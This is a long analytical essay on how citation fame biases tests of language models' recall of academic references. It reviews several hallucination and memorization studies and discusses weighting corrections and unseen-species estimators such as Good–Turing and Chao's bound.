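Models usually recall references to famous papers best. Every time a researcher cites a paper, its authors, title, year and venue appear in another bibliography, and lecture notes and blog posts repeat the details of the best-known papers. The training data may therefore contain the reference for a famous paper thousands of times, and the reference for an obscure one only once or twice.

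In the successive-sampling model, this repetition should give a famous paper a higher pᵢ, because training has reinforced its details, and a larger weight, because its title is a more likely continuation of a text about the topic. However, a paper can be high on one and low on the other.

Researchers usually can't count how often a paper appears in a model's training text, so they use its citation count instead. *Dreaming Up Authors* (Zhong, Yirga and colleagues, 2026) checked this substitute by searching two open collections of training text for the titles and first authors of 6,048 papers. Papers with fewer than five citations hardly ever appeared, and papers with more than 128 appeared consistently more often. The counts are rough because a difference in capitalization or punctuation made the search miss a paper.

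The best evidence for a link between how often a title appears and how well a model memorizes it comes from news headlines. *Generative News Recommendation Reproduces Popularity* (2026) studies a model that recommends a reader's next article by writing its title. Titles that appeared more often in about 20 million reading sessions were better memorized (a correlation of 0.30 for exact memorization and 0.33 for approximate), and the model wrote better-memorized titles more often (0.20 and 0.31). The correlations are modest, but the model wrote one title 25,840 times.

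### A hundred references from GPT-4.1

*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025), a revised and longer version of *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, measured how accuracy rises with citation counts. Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics and looked up all 100 references in Google Scholar. Fifteen were fully correct, 68 matched real papers but had some wrong details, and 17 matched no paper.

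For 81 of the real papers, Niimi used a program to convert the model's reference and the true one into lists of numbers and measure how similar the lists were. A perfect copy scores 1, but a reference with invented coauthors, journal and page numbers still scored 0.80. The correlation between similarity and the logarithm of the citation count was 0.75. On the fitted line, each doubling of a paper's citations adds about 0.06 to the similarity.

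Niimi also reports two citation thresholds. The first, at about 90 citations, is the halfway point of an S-shaped curve fitted to the data, where Niimi thinks the model begins to shift from making up details to remembering them. Niimi sees the second, at 1,248 citations, as a saturation point beyond which the model reproduces references almost word for word. The first version of the paper put them at roughly 100 and 1,000.

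The second threshold, 1,248, is only the citation count of the least-cited paper that GPT-4.1 reproduced almost perfectly. GPT-4.1 can still get more frequently cited papers wrong, and it gave the wrong year, journal and last author for one with 12,218 citations. The fitted curve also rises gradually. With similarity rescaled so that the worst reference scores 0 and the best scores 1, the curve is at 0.50 for 90 citations, 0.80 for 1,248 and 0.92 for 10,000.

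Fame can even cause errors when several famous papers resemble each other, which Niimi calls memory interference. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published "Generative adversarial nets" in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in 2020. GPT-4.1 listed the right authors but gave the title as "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", which is not the title of either paper.

Niimi also compared references above and below the median of 818 citations. On a scale from 0 (invented) to 2 (completely right), those above the median averaged 1.25 and those below it 0.73. Invented papers have no citations, so if Niimi counted all 17 of them as having zero, they all fell into the lower group, where the real papers averaged 1.09. Most of the gap would then come from including invented papers in the lower group.

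### Which details does the model learn first?

For the 68 partly wrong references, Niimi recorded which fields were correct and how this varied with the logarithm of the citation count:

| Field | Correlation with log citations |
|---|---|
| Title | 0.60 |
| Coauthors | 0.57 |
| First author | 0.50 |
| Journal | 0.37 |
| Pages | 0.31 |
| Volume | 0.25 |
| Year | 0.04 |

Titles and first authors became more accurate as citations increased, starting from fairly low counts. Coauthors and journals were almost always wrong for papers with fewer than about 1,000 citations. Niimi's explanation is that people often mention a paper's title and first author in ordinary text, but rarely give the other details outside a reference list. This fits Topaz and colleagues' finding that models often named the right first author and invented the rest.

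It is harder to accept Niimi's conclusion that GPT-4.1 hardly memorizes publication years and instead guesses them from when a topic was active. The prompt asked for recent papers and included a template with 2023 as the year. In the four faulty references Niimi analyses in detail, the model gave 2023 every time, although the real papers date from 2020 to 2022. It may have copied the template or given a recent year because the prompt asked for recent papers. In Topaz and colleagues' test, 96% of verifiable references had the right year, so models can produce correct years.

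Niimi's study covers only 100 references, all from one discipline and all listed by GPT-4.1. Their median citation count is 818, compared with 7 for the 1.9 million papers that Zhong and colleagues collected. Because the sample includes only papers that GPT-4.1 listed, the model probably recalls the little-cited ones better than it recalls most papers with so few citations. The correlation of 0.75 therefore describes how accuracy varies among listed papers, and the effect of fame across all papers could be larger.

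### Larger models recall less famous papers

How famous a paper has to be also depends on the model. Smith and colleagues, who checked 8,913 references from 38 models, fitted their S-shaped curve to 16 of the models, which had between 1 and 405 billion parameters (weights). The predicted quality of a model's references on a topic is

quality = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), with z = 1.48 × log₁₀P + 0.46 × log₁₀S − 5.19,

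where P is the number of parameters in billions and S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, a stand-in for the topic's share of the training text. For their smallest and largest topics, the formula gives these values:

| Model size | 32 works | 1,200,000 works |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| 405 billion parameters | 0.35 | 0.81 |

The formula accounts for 60% of the variation in quality, with 42% from model size and a further 18% from the topic. Making a model ten times larger raises the predicted quality as much as multiplying the number of works on the topic by about 1,600.

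A topic's size is a poor guide to the fame of any one paper on it, so Smith and colleagues also used OpenAlex to look up citation counts for the references that models recalled correctly. The median was 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B, 806 for the 405B version, and 589 for another model built from the 405B version. Across ten models, the median fell by more than half with each tenfold increase in model size. About 10% of the references had no clear match in OpenAlex. These were probably to obscure papers, so the true medians may be somewhat lower.

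This fits the idea that a small model retains only what appears very often in its training data, while a larger one also retains papers that appear less often. But even the largest models' correct references were mostly to papers with hundreds of citations.

### What GPT-4o lists for a given paper

Algaba and colleagues compared GPT-4o's choice of references with the human-written reference lists of 10,000 papers. They gave the model each paper's title, authors, year, venue and abstract. The papers cited 274,951 works, and GPT-4o produced almost as many references, about 43% of which matched a real publication.

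About 90% of these real publications were among the 10% most cited in their field and year, and over 60% were in the top 1%. The share in the top 1% was more than twice as high as among the works that the papers themselves cited. GPT-4o also listed 29% of its real references for more than one paper.

GPT-4o's real references had a higher median citation count even when Algaba and colleagues compared them with only the most-cited works in each paper's bibliography. If a paper cited 30 works and GPT-4o gave 13 real ones, they compared those 13 with the paper's 13 most-cited references. They matched the numbers because GPT-4o's shorter list might have been just the best-known part of a normal reference list. The higher median shows that GPT-4o was not just naming the most famous works the paper cited, and only 9% of its real references appeared in the paper's bibliography.

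The control can't show whether GPT-4o tries to cite famous papers more often or just gets them right more often, because the comparison excludes references that match no publication. Suppose a topic has 50 famous papers and 950 others. The model is 20 times as likely to try to cite a given famous paper first as a given other paper, and its reference is recognizable 90% of the time for famous papers and 45% for the others. Famous papers then make up 51% of the first references it attempts, but 68% of those that a checker can match to a real paper.

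### Asking for recent or seminal work

In Naser's test of ten models, the median citation count of confirmed references ranged from 359 for Kimi K2.5 to about 1,130 for GPT-5-nano. Naser puts the median citation counts for the four fields at 50 to 100.

The two GPT-5 models had the highest medians and the lowest hallucination rates. This seems to conflict with Smith and colleagues' finding that better models recall less famous papers, but the GPT-5 models also gave the fewest references, and a model that lists famous papers first may stop before it reaches less famous ones. When Naser tested two sizes of the same model, the larger had a slightly lower median, in line with Smith and colleagues. The medians were 1,036 for GPT-5-mini and 1,133 for the smaller GPT-5-nano, and 630 for Llama 4 Maverick and 675 for the smaller Llama 4 Scout.

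When Naser asked for recent work, 74.1% of the references went unconfirmed, compared with 55.0% for seminal work. The gap was 12 points for GPT-5-mini and 24 for Llama 4 Scout. Fame may also explain this difference. Naser argues that seminal papers appear in many training documents, while recent papers may appear in few or none. Age and fame are hard to separate here because the prompt for recent work covered 2020 to 2025, and some of those papers may have come out after a model's training data ended.

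The study's lower overall rate of 41.7% appears to include papers that models picked from supplied lists. If the recent and seminal prompts produced equally many references, their combined rate was 64.6%. References from supplied lists would then have to make up at least 35% of the total to bring the overall rate down to 41.7%, even if the check confirmed every one of them.

Naser's statistical test suggests an even larger share. About 23,000 references split evenly between the two prompts would be expected to produce its chi-squared value of 917.6. That is only a third of the 69,557 references in the study. About 30% of the remaining references would then have gone unconfirmed, even if models had copied all of them from supplied lists. A rate that high would point to problems with reading or matching the references, not with the models' memory.

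If many of the confirmed references came from supplied lists, the median citation counts partly reflect which papers Naser put on those lists. They are therefore weaker evidence about recall than the counts from Smith and colleagues or Algaba and colleagues, whose models had to come up with every paper themselves.

### Supporting a claim or disputing it

The preference for famous papers also depends on why a text cites a paper. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 1,746 papers from three 2025 conferences on language processing and removed each sentence containing a citation. They gave six models the sentences before and after the gap, the section heading, and the paper's title, venue and year, and asked for a new sentence citing as many real papers as the original had.

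Another model then classified each sentence as supporting (using the cited work as evidence or as a method), contrasting (disagreeing with the work or presenting it as a rival) or mentioning (giving background). The papers that the human authors cited in contrasting sentences had 322 citations on average, compared with 583 for those in supporting sentences and 670 for those in mentioning sentences.

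The models favoured famous papers most when supporting a claim, where the papers they cited had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those humans cited. The gap was much smaller in contrasting sentences, and two models, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose less-cited papers than humans did. The more noticeable difference in contrasting sentences was age, with the models choosing papers 1.6 to 3.3 years older than those humans chose. According to the paper's abstract, the preference for popular work is also stronger in contrasting citations, but its results show the opposite.

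Liu and colleagues suggest that highly cited papers may appear more often in approving contexts in the training text. If so, how likely a model is to list a famous paper depends on the surrounding sentences as well as the topic. A request for "ten papers on coral bleaching" might then produce more famous papers than a request for ten papers that dispute a particular claim about bleaching.

The ratios are less exact than they look. Only 40–82% of the models' references matched a database record, compared with 87% of the human ones, and the rest were left out. Liu and colleagues also compared all the models' supporting sentences with all the human ones, rather than comparing sentences written for the same gap in the text. Models often wrote a supporting sentence where the human author had written a critical one, so the two sets come from partly different contexts.

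### Is it fame, or something that goes with it?

Famous papers differ from obscure ones in other ways that could also affect what a model lists. For example, older papers have had more time to collect citations. Age can't explain the results of Algaba and colleagues, though, because they ranked papers against others from the same field and year. The references GPT-4o listed that do exist also had the same median publication year as the true references, while its invented ones tended to be more recent.

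Open access is harder to rule out. In Naser's study, 77–92% of confirmed references were to papers that anyone can read for free, compared with Naser's estimate of 50–55% for the literature as a whole. Training text may include the full text of free papers more often than that of paywalled ones. But free papers also tend to be cited more, so a preference for famous papers would produce some of the same pattern. Comparing free and paywalled papers from the same field and year, with equal citation counts, would help separate the two effects.

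The real references GPT-4o listed also had shorter titles and fewer authors than the original references, usually one to three authors instead of two to six. Algaba and colleagues expected this, since longer phrases are harder to learn and to reproduce without a mistake. Short titles also attract more citations, so the effects of title length and fame are again hard to separate.

Zhong and colleagues tried to separate the effects of fame and title length statistically by giving models paper titles and asking for the authors. After they controlled for title length, number of authors, publication year and field, each doubling of a paper's citations reduced the odds of an error by 34–36%. Title length had no significant effect. This is good evidence that fame itself affects how well a model knows a paper's authors. It doesn't show whether short titles make a model more likely to list a paper,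 because the test supplied the titles.

The prompt may also ask for famous papers. Naser's prompt for seminal work requested "the most important and influential papers", and the one for recent work asked for "the most significant recent advances". A model that answers with highly cited papers is following instructions. The wording can't be the whole cause, because Algaba and colleagues and Smith and colleagues asked only for relevant references and still got mostly well-known work. But a tester who wants to know how much fame affects recall should leave out words like "influential" and "significant".

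### Prominent authors on papers that don't exist

Fame seems to affect even invented references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers and PubMed Central, a collection of biomedical journal articles. Some references failed to match a publication even before language models became common, for instance because of formatting errors, so the researchers took that earlier failure rate as a baseline and attributed the later rise to hallucination. They estimate that papers from these four sources contained about 147,000 hallucinated references in 2025.

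They then looked at the authors named in hallucinated references in arXiv preprints. These names were 22% less likely than those in real references to match an actual researcher. When they did match, the researchers had 69% more publications and 58% more citations than those named in real references from the same month and field, so a familiar name is poor evidence that a reference is real. A likely explanation for the pattern is that a prominent researcher's name appears so often in text on a subject that a model attaches it to a plausible title.

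In papers with hallucinated references, the real references also favoured prominent authors more than references in similar papers did. Zhao, Wang and colleagues think language models may have suggested many of these real references too. But researchers with few earlier publications wrote a disproportionate share of the papers with hallucinated references, and they might cite well-known authors more often even without a model's help. The audit is therefore only indirect evidence of which real papers models tend to list, unlike the tests in which researchers prompted the models themselves.

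## How far can famous papers distort the estimate?

A list made up mostly of famous papers reveals little about the rest of a field. Since models also tend to know famous papers best, the accuracy of such a list will usually be higher than the model's average knowledge. To work out how much higher, we can divide the target set into canonical works, which researchers cite so often that most accounts of the field mention them, and all other papers. The size of the error then depends on four numbers:

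- **w** is the share of the target set that consists of canonical works.
- **q** is the share of the model's list that consists of canonical works.
- **a_C** is the share of canonical works that the model would cite correctly.
- **a_T** is the share of other papers that the model would cite correctly.

Suppose for now that the listed papers in each group are typical of that group. Then

list accuracy = q × a_C + (1 − q) × a_T

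average knowledge = w × a_C + (1 − w) × a_T

and the difference between them is

bias = (q − w) × (a_C − a_T).

The bias is zero if canonical works are as common in the list as in the target set, or if the model knows canonical works and other papers equally well. Suppose instead that canonical works make up 10% of the target set but 90% of the list, and that the model cites 90% of them correctly but only 10% of other papers. The list is then 82% accurate, but the model can correctly cite only 18% of the target set, so the list overstates the model's knowledge by 64 percentage points.

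Less extreme assumptions still produce large errors. This table gives the bias in percentage points when canonical works are 10% of the target set:

| Canonical share of the list | a_C − a_T = 20 points | a_C − a_T = 50 points | a_C − a_T = 80 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4 | 10 | 16 |
| 60% | 10 | 25 | 40 |
| 90% | 16 | 40 | 64 |

A list can also understate average knowledge, for instance if the prompt asks for little-known papers. But the possible error in that direction is much smaller. In the 82% example, a list without any canonical works would be 10% accurate, only 8 points below the average.

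The example's canonical share of 90% may be too high. Algaba and colleagues found a similar share among GPT-4o's real references, but these were only 43% of the total, and nobody knows which papers, if any, the rest were attempts at. Suppose a model makes 50 attempts at canonical works and 50 at other papers, and a checker can recognise only the correct ones. At the rates in the example, the checker would recognise 45 canonical works and 5 other papers. Canonical works would then be 90% of the recognised references but only half of the attempts, and the bias would be 32 points instead of 64. The list would be 50% accurate, which is closer to GPT-4o's 43% than the 82% in the first example.

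### A better model can get a lower score

Models also differ in how often they list canonical works, and this can reverse a ranking. In another invented example, model B knows both groups of papers better than model A, but it lists more of the lesser-known ones:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical works it would cite correctly | 96% | 98% |
| Other papers it would cite correctly | 20% | 50% |
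| Canonical share of its list | 100% | 40% |
| List accuracy | 96% | 69% |
| Average knowledge, if 10% of papers are canonical | 28% | 55% |

Model B knows about twice as much as model A but scores 27 points lower. To match model A's score, about 96% of the works it lists would have to be canonical. With one lesser-known paper in every list of ten, it would score 93%, still below model A.

Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. In Australian health surveys from 2004–05, Indigenous Australians had higher rates of long-term circulatory disease than the general population in every age group above 24. However, their overall rate was lower (12% against 18%) because their population was younger.

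Selection can reverse rankings in other tests of language models too. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) examines tests of whether a model's answers depend on its written reasoning. Some testers score only the problems the model answered correctly. When Pan and Pan simulated this practice, a model with a true score of 45% scored 50%, while one with a true score of 70% scored 31%. The example depends on models reaching some answers by shortcuts, which Pan and Pan did not detect in their main tests of real models.

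### Does this explain Naser's results?

In Naser's comparison of ten models, the two GPT-5 models gave the fewest references, the most-cited ones and the lowest error rates. The figures for seven of the models are:

| Model | References given | Not confirmed | Median citations of confirmed references |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 3,555 | 11.4% | 1,036 |
| GPT-5-nano | 3,293 | 23.3% | about 1,130 |
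| Llama 4 Maverick | 8,105 | 33.5% | 630 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7,824 | 45.3% | 743 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6,802 | 47.2% | 359 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7,745 | 48.8% | 743 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6,834 | 56.8% | 362 |

Fame and accuracy also moved together between model generations. From GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5-mini, the median citation count rose and the error rate fell. From Claude Haiku 3.5 to 4.5, the median halved and the error rate rose.

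The bias can produce differences this large even between models that know the same amount. Suppose GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 both cited 90% of canonical works and 10% of other papers correctly. They would get their actual scores if canonical works made up about 98% of GPT-5-mini's list and 42% of Haiku 4.5's.

This fits Naser's results but doesn't prove that the models differ mainly in which papers they list. GPT-5-mini may have learned more. Fame can't explain why GPT-5-nano made twice as many errors as GPT-5-mini, since GPT-5-nano's confirmed references had slightly more citations. Llama 4 Maverick also made fewer errors than Claude Haiku 3.5, though its papers were less famous. The median citation counts cover only confirmed references, so a model that listed both famous and obscure papers but got only the famous ones right would also have a high median.

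The short lists of the GPT-5 models are also ambiguous, because a model can raise its accuracy by stopping early. *I-CALM* (2026) tests models that may decline to answer by asking for a best guess after each refusal, to see whether the withheld answers were mostly wrong. A tester could similarly ask GPT-5-mini to continue each list until it was as long as the other models' lists. If the added references were mostly wrong, the model had stopped at a sensible point, but if they were mostly right but less famous, its short lists had left out some of what it knew.

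### Weighting by citation count

An obvious correction is to sort papers into bands by citation count, measure accuracy in each band, and average the results, weighting each band by its share of the target set. Epidemiologists do much the same with age groups when they compare disease rates in young and old populations. In the first example, this gives 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 10% = 18%, which equals the average knowledge.

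This is a form of inverse-probability weighting, which weights each observed case by the inverse of its chance of being observed. In the example, canonical works are nine times as common in the list as in the target set, so each counts as a ninth of a paper. Other papers are a ninth as common in the list as in the target set, so each counts as nine papers. According to *Combining Multiple Imputation and Inverse-Probability Weighting*, the aim is to rebalance the observed cases so that they represent the whole sample.

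Weighting also makes the estimate less precise. In the example, lists of ten on 24 topics give 240 references, but only 24 are to lesser-known papers, and these receive nine tenths of the weight. The weighted estimate of 18% has a standard error of 5 to 6 percentage points, even if we treat all the references as independent.

A more serious difficulty is that weighting a self-selected sample relies on assumptions about how the selection works. *Comments on “Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples”* lists four: every member of the population has some chance of selection (positivity), known characteristics such as a paper's citation count explain which members are selected, selections are independent, and a separate representative survey records the same characteristics. An index such as OpenAlex can stand in for that survey, because it has citation counts for both the papers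 the model listed and those it didn't. The other three assumptions are doubtful for a model's list, in which each reference can influence the next.

To see what goes wrong, suppose that a tester collects lists of ten on 20 topics with 1,000 papers each. The 200 references break down as follows:

| Citation band | Share of the target set | Listed references | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 10% | 150 | 135 (90%) |
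| Middle | 40% | 30 | 15 (50%) |
| Bottom | 50% | 0 | unknown |
| No matching paper | – | 20 | 0 |

The unweighted list accuracy is 150 out of 200, or 75%.

### Papers that the model never lists

The model listed nothing from the bottom band, so there is no result to weight. The top and middle bands contribute 0.1 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 29 points to the average. The bottom band could contribute from 0 to 50 points, so the weighted estimate is between 29% and 79%.

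Collecting more lists would help if the low-citation band were empty by chance. Chen, Li and Wu (2023), in *Dealing with undercoverage for non-probability survey samples*, distinguish stochastic from deterministic gaps in a sample and argue that existing weighting methods can deal with the stochastic ones. But if a model practically never lists papers with few citations, more lists won't fill the band.

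The tester could instead fit a curve of accuracy against citations and extend it to the bottom band. *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (2018), which addresses the same problem in medicine, explains that weighting fails when some people had no chance of joining a trial, and that estimates from a fitted model then depend heavily on whether the model is right. For references, the curve would have to predict accuracy for half of the literature from papers that are all better known.

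A narrower question would be safer. *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives guidance on choosing which quantity to estimate when positivity fails. Here, the tester could limit the target set to the top and middle bands, for which the weighted accuracy is 58%, though even that is probably too high.

### The best-known papers in each band

The model listed 30 of the 8,000 papers in the middle band, and it can probably cite those 30 more accurately than most of the others. If it could correctly cite only 20% of the papers it left out, the figure for the whole band would be about 20%, not the estimated 50%. Since the band makes up 40% of the target set, the weighted estimate would be 12 points too high.

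For two groups of papers, we can write down the bias that remains after weighting. Let b_C and b_T be the model's accuracy on the canonical works and other papers that it actually listed. Then

remaining bias = w × (b_C − a_C) + (1 − w) × (b_T − a_T).

Weighting corrects the mix of canonical and other papers, but it can't correct for which papers the model lists within each group. It also makes the estimate depend mostly on the lesser-known papers, and the few of those that the model lists may be the least typical.

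Statisticians would call the unlisted papers missing data. Inverse-probability weighting works if the data are missing at random, meaning that the chance of being missing depends only on things the researcher has recorded. A model's list violates this condition if the model omits papers because it can't recall them, since whether a result is missing then depends on the result itself.

A similar problem arises when companies judge a chatbot by the few users who leave feedback. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) proposes weighting the feedback by topic, because some topics attract more feedback. The method assumes that, within a topic, satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to respond, which the paper calls "a strong assumption".

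Pan and Pan measured how much weighting helps in a case where they knew the right answer. They gave the Chinese model GLM-5.3 1,000 arithmetic problems, then changed one intermediate value in each and checked whether the model's new answer was right. It was right for 50.7% of all problems but for 58.1% of those it had originally answered correctly, a gap of 7.4 points. The originally correct problems tended to have fewer steps. Weighting them to match the full set's mix of step counts removed only 23–34% of the gap. One reason is that weighting put more emphasis on longer problems, and the longer problems that the model had originally answered correctly were less typical of problems with the same number of steps.

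Narrower citation bands would leave less room for the model to choose its best-known papers, but more bands would be empty. Citations are also an imperfect guide to what a model knows. Even in Niimi's study of GPT-4.1, they accounted for only 56% of the variation in accuracy.

Collecting more lists doesn't remove the bias. In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) took conversations in which people had rated every response from a language model, and drew samples in which responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as others. The average rating remained biased as the samples grew, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true average much less than 95% of the time. Kawano and colleagues note that an assumption about the selection can't be checked with the selected data alone. They recommend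 drawing a random sample with known probabilities instead. For references, this means the tester rather than the model has to choose the papers.

Large public surveys have had the same problem. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) examines two that overestimated vaccination rates by at least ten percentage points, despite measures to reduce selection bias.

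### Fabricated references have no band

The 20 fabricated references in the example have no citation count, so the tester has to decide what to do with them. Leaving them out raises the unweighted accuracy from 75% to 83%, which rewards the model for inventing papers instead of garbling real ones. Keeping them means guessing which papers the model was trying to cite:

| Treatment of the 20 fabricated references | Weighted estimate |
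|---|---|
| Leave them out | 29–79% |
| Count them as failed attempts at top-band papers | 28–78% |
| Count them as failed attempts at middle-band papers | 21–71% |
| Count them as failed attempts at bottom-band papers | 29% |

The last row gives a single figure only because it treats 20 invented references as evidence that the model knows nothing in the bottom band. That is a guess, since the model may not have been trying to cite any particular paper. In the test of GPT-4o by Algaba and colleagues, this approach would require such a guess for more than half of the references.

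A tester could weight by publication year instead, since even an invented reference usually has one. This could matter a lot, because Xu and colleagues found that the share of invalid references rose from 28% for those dated 2000 to 99% for those dated 2025. But the model invents the year along with the rest of a fabricated reference, so many fabrications dated 2025 don't show how many real papers from 2025 it knows.

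### When the unweighted score is the right one

Someone who asks for ten references wants to know how many are correct, and unweighted list accuracy measures this directly. In the ranking example, model A would give this person 9.6 correct references on average and model B only 6.9. Model B could cite more of the papers that neither model listed, but that makes no difference to the user.

Famous papers are also often the right ones to suggest. A student who is new to a subject should probably start with widely cited works, and ten random papers would be less helpful. Algaba and colleagues compared GPT-4o's suggested titles with the title and abstract of the paper they were meant for. The suggestions were about as similar to the paper as the works it cited, and much more similar than random references from the same field. Invented references scored slightly higher than real ones, so similarity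 doesn't show that a suggested paper exists. About 22% of the real suggestions appeared in the bibliography of at least one of the 10,000 papers in the study.

Average knowledge, as defined so far, gives a paper that nobody has cited the same weight as the most influential work in the field. A tester could reasonably weight papers by citation count instead. If canonical works are 10% of the papers but receive 60% of the citations, average knowledge in the first example rises from 18% to 58%, and the bias of the 82% list shrinks from 64 points to 24. How much a list overstates a model's knowledge therefore depends partly on which papers the tester thinks the model should know.

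The unweighted score is less useful to a specialist who already knows the canonical works. Model B would give this reader three correct references to lesser-known papers per list and three incorrect ones, while model A would give none. A score from broad topics may also not apply to narrower questions. If a specialised request lowers the canonical share of the list from 90% to 30%, the expected accuracy in the first example falls from 82% to 34%, although the model's knowledge has not changed.

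## Can repeated lists reveal how much the model has left out?

Weighting can't correct for papers that a model never lists, but repeating the request may show roughly how many there are. If ten lists on a topic all contain the same ten papers, an eleventh will probably contain them too. If many papers appear in only one of the ten lists, the model could probably have listed others that it didn't. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many species a survey has missed.

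### From butterflies to references

In the early 1940s, after two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya, the naturalist Corbet asked the statistician Ronald Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. Corbet had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and 24 four times. As Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu recount in *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2016), Good and Toulmin later found a formula that gives an estimate by alternately adding and subtracting these counts: 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … = 75 new species.

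The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, is simpler but covers only the next observation. If n₁ items have appeared exactly once in n observations, the probability that the next observation is something new is about n₁/n. This is because any of the n observations could have come last, and it would then have been new only if its item appeared nowhere else, which is true of n₁ of them. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) gives a limit of 2/(n + 1) for the estimate's bias, or about two percentage points after 100 observations.

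Suppose a tester collects ten lists of ten papers on one topic, and all 100 references match real papers. The references cover 40 different papers, of which 20 appear in one list, 8 in two lists and 12 in three or more. Each list contains, on average, two papers found in no other list, so an eleventh list should contain about two new papers.

If 80% of the next list will be papers already seen, dividing the 40 papers by 80% gives an estimate of 50 papers that the model could list. The true total is probably higher, because this estimate assumes that the model lists the missing papers as readily as the others, and they are probably missing because it lists them less readily. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) starts from the same calculation to count the distinct meanings in a model's sampled answers, and notes that the result is undefined when every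 sample has a different meaning.

### At least how many papers are missing?

The statistician Anne Chao used this last point to derive a lower bound. *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality* (Chao and Colwell, 2017) explains the bound with the Good–Turing estimate. Let T be the number of lists, Q₁ the number of papers in exactly one list, and Q₂ the number in exactly two.

Together, the unseen papers should contribute Q₁/T = 2 papers to the next list. Dividing 2 by a typical unseen paper's chance of appearing in a given list would give the number of unseen papers. We don't know that chance, but it should be no higher than the chance for a paper that has appeared once, which the Good–Turing method estimates as 2Q₂/((T − 1)Q₁) = 16/180, or about 9%. Dividing 2 by 16/180 gives 22.5 unseen papers. If the unseen papers appear less often than that, there must be more of them.

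The basic version of the bound, for separate observations rather than lists, is slightly higher:

| Version | Formula | Unseen papers, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Q₁²/(2Q₂) | 25 |
| For lists | (T − 1)/T × Q₁²/(2Q₂) | 22.5 |

The basic version treats the references as one long series of draws, in which any two draws could produce the same paper. But when no list repeats an item, a paper seen twice must come from two different lists. Ten lists make 45 pairs, while the basic version in effect assumes 10²/2 = 50. The factor of 9/10 corrects for this. The factor would be 1/2 for two lists and 99/100 for a hundred, so the correction matters only when there are few lists.

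Ten lists give only a rough estimate. Chao and Colwell's formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 7.5 to 67.5 for the estimate of 22.5. If no paper appears in two lists, a modified formula replaces Q₁²/(2Q₂) with Q₁(Q₁ − 1)/2, but an estimate without any overlap is little more than a guess.

A tester can check the estimate by collecting more lists. By Chao and Colwell's method, about 15 more lists should bring the total from 40 papers to 56, which is 90% of the estimated 62.5, and about 71 more should bring it to nearly all of them. If new papers keep turning up well beyond that point, the estimate was too low.

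### Papers that almost never appear

The bound is close to the true number when the rarest papers all have about the same chance of being listed. The earlier temperature example meets this condition, because at a temperature of 1 each of its 90 low-weight papers appeared in about 6% of lists. Ten lists would miss about 48 of the 100 papers on average, and the formula gives 46 when applied to the expected counts.

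We can add 900 papers to this example that the model could cite correctly but that each appear in only one list in 10,000. The average number of missing papers then rises to almost 950, but the estimate rises only from 46 to 48. Ten lists would contain about one of the 900, which isn't enough to show that the rest exist.

*The Rest is Silence* (2025), which applies the method to music history, likewise describes the result as the minimum number of unseen items. Repeated lists can therefore show that a model has left out a lot, but a low result doesn't rule that out.

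### Counting theorems and diseases

Li and colleagues applied this kind of estimate to the theorems and diseases that nine language models listed, with a method they call KnowSum. For theorems, the method works as follows:

1. **Generation.** The researchers send the same prompt many times at a temperature of 1. It asks for 20 theorems and encourages variety and less familiar examples.
2. **Checking.** A program looks up each name in Wikipedia, the mathematics index MathSciNet and the proof collection ProofWiki, and keeps those it finds.
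3. **Clustering.** The program groups different names for the same theorem, mainly by the web page they lead to.
4. **Counting.** It counts how many theorems appeared once, twice, three times and so on.
5. **Extrapolation.** A smoothed version of the butterfly formula estimates how many new theorems would appear if the researchers asked 100 times as many further questions.

If n₁ theorems appeared once, n₂ twice and so on, the original formula for t times as many further questions is

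new items = t × n₁ − t² × n₂ + t³ × n₃ − …

With t = 1, this is the calculation for the butterflies. With t = 100, a single theorem that appeared five times would add ten billion to the estimate. Smoothing therefore multiplies each term by a factor that shrinks quickly enough to cancel the growing powers of t. It also leaves out theorems that appeared more than k times, where k is 6, 8 or 10.

For diseases, the researchers asked for 50 names at a time and matched them to the Disease Ontology, a standard catalogue. They summarise their results by saying that models reveal about 20–50% of their estimated knowledge, but many ratios in their own table are higher. Of 36 ratios for theorems and diseases, under strict and looser definitions of each, 21 are above 50%. For theorems in the strict sense, seven of the nine models had already shown 59–84% of their estimated total:

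| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Share seen | Valid answers (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 84% | 488,000 |
| Llama 3 3B | 1,035 | 1,331 | 78% | 429,000 |
| GPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 82% | 545,000 |
| Mistral 7B | 753 | 1,194 | 63% | 17,000 |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 59% | 536,000 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 444 | 1,162 | 38% | 95,000 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 148 | 241 | 61% | 570,000 |
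| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 60% | 92,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 19% | 461,000 |

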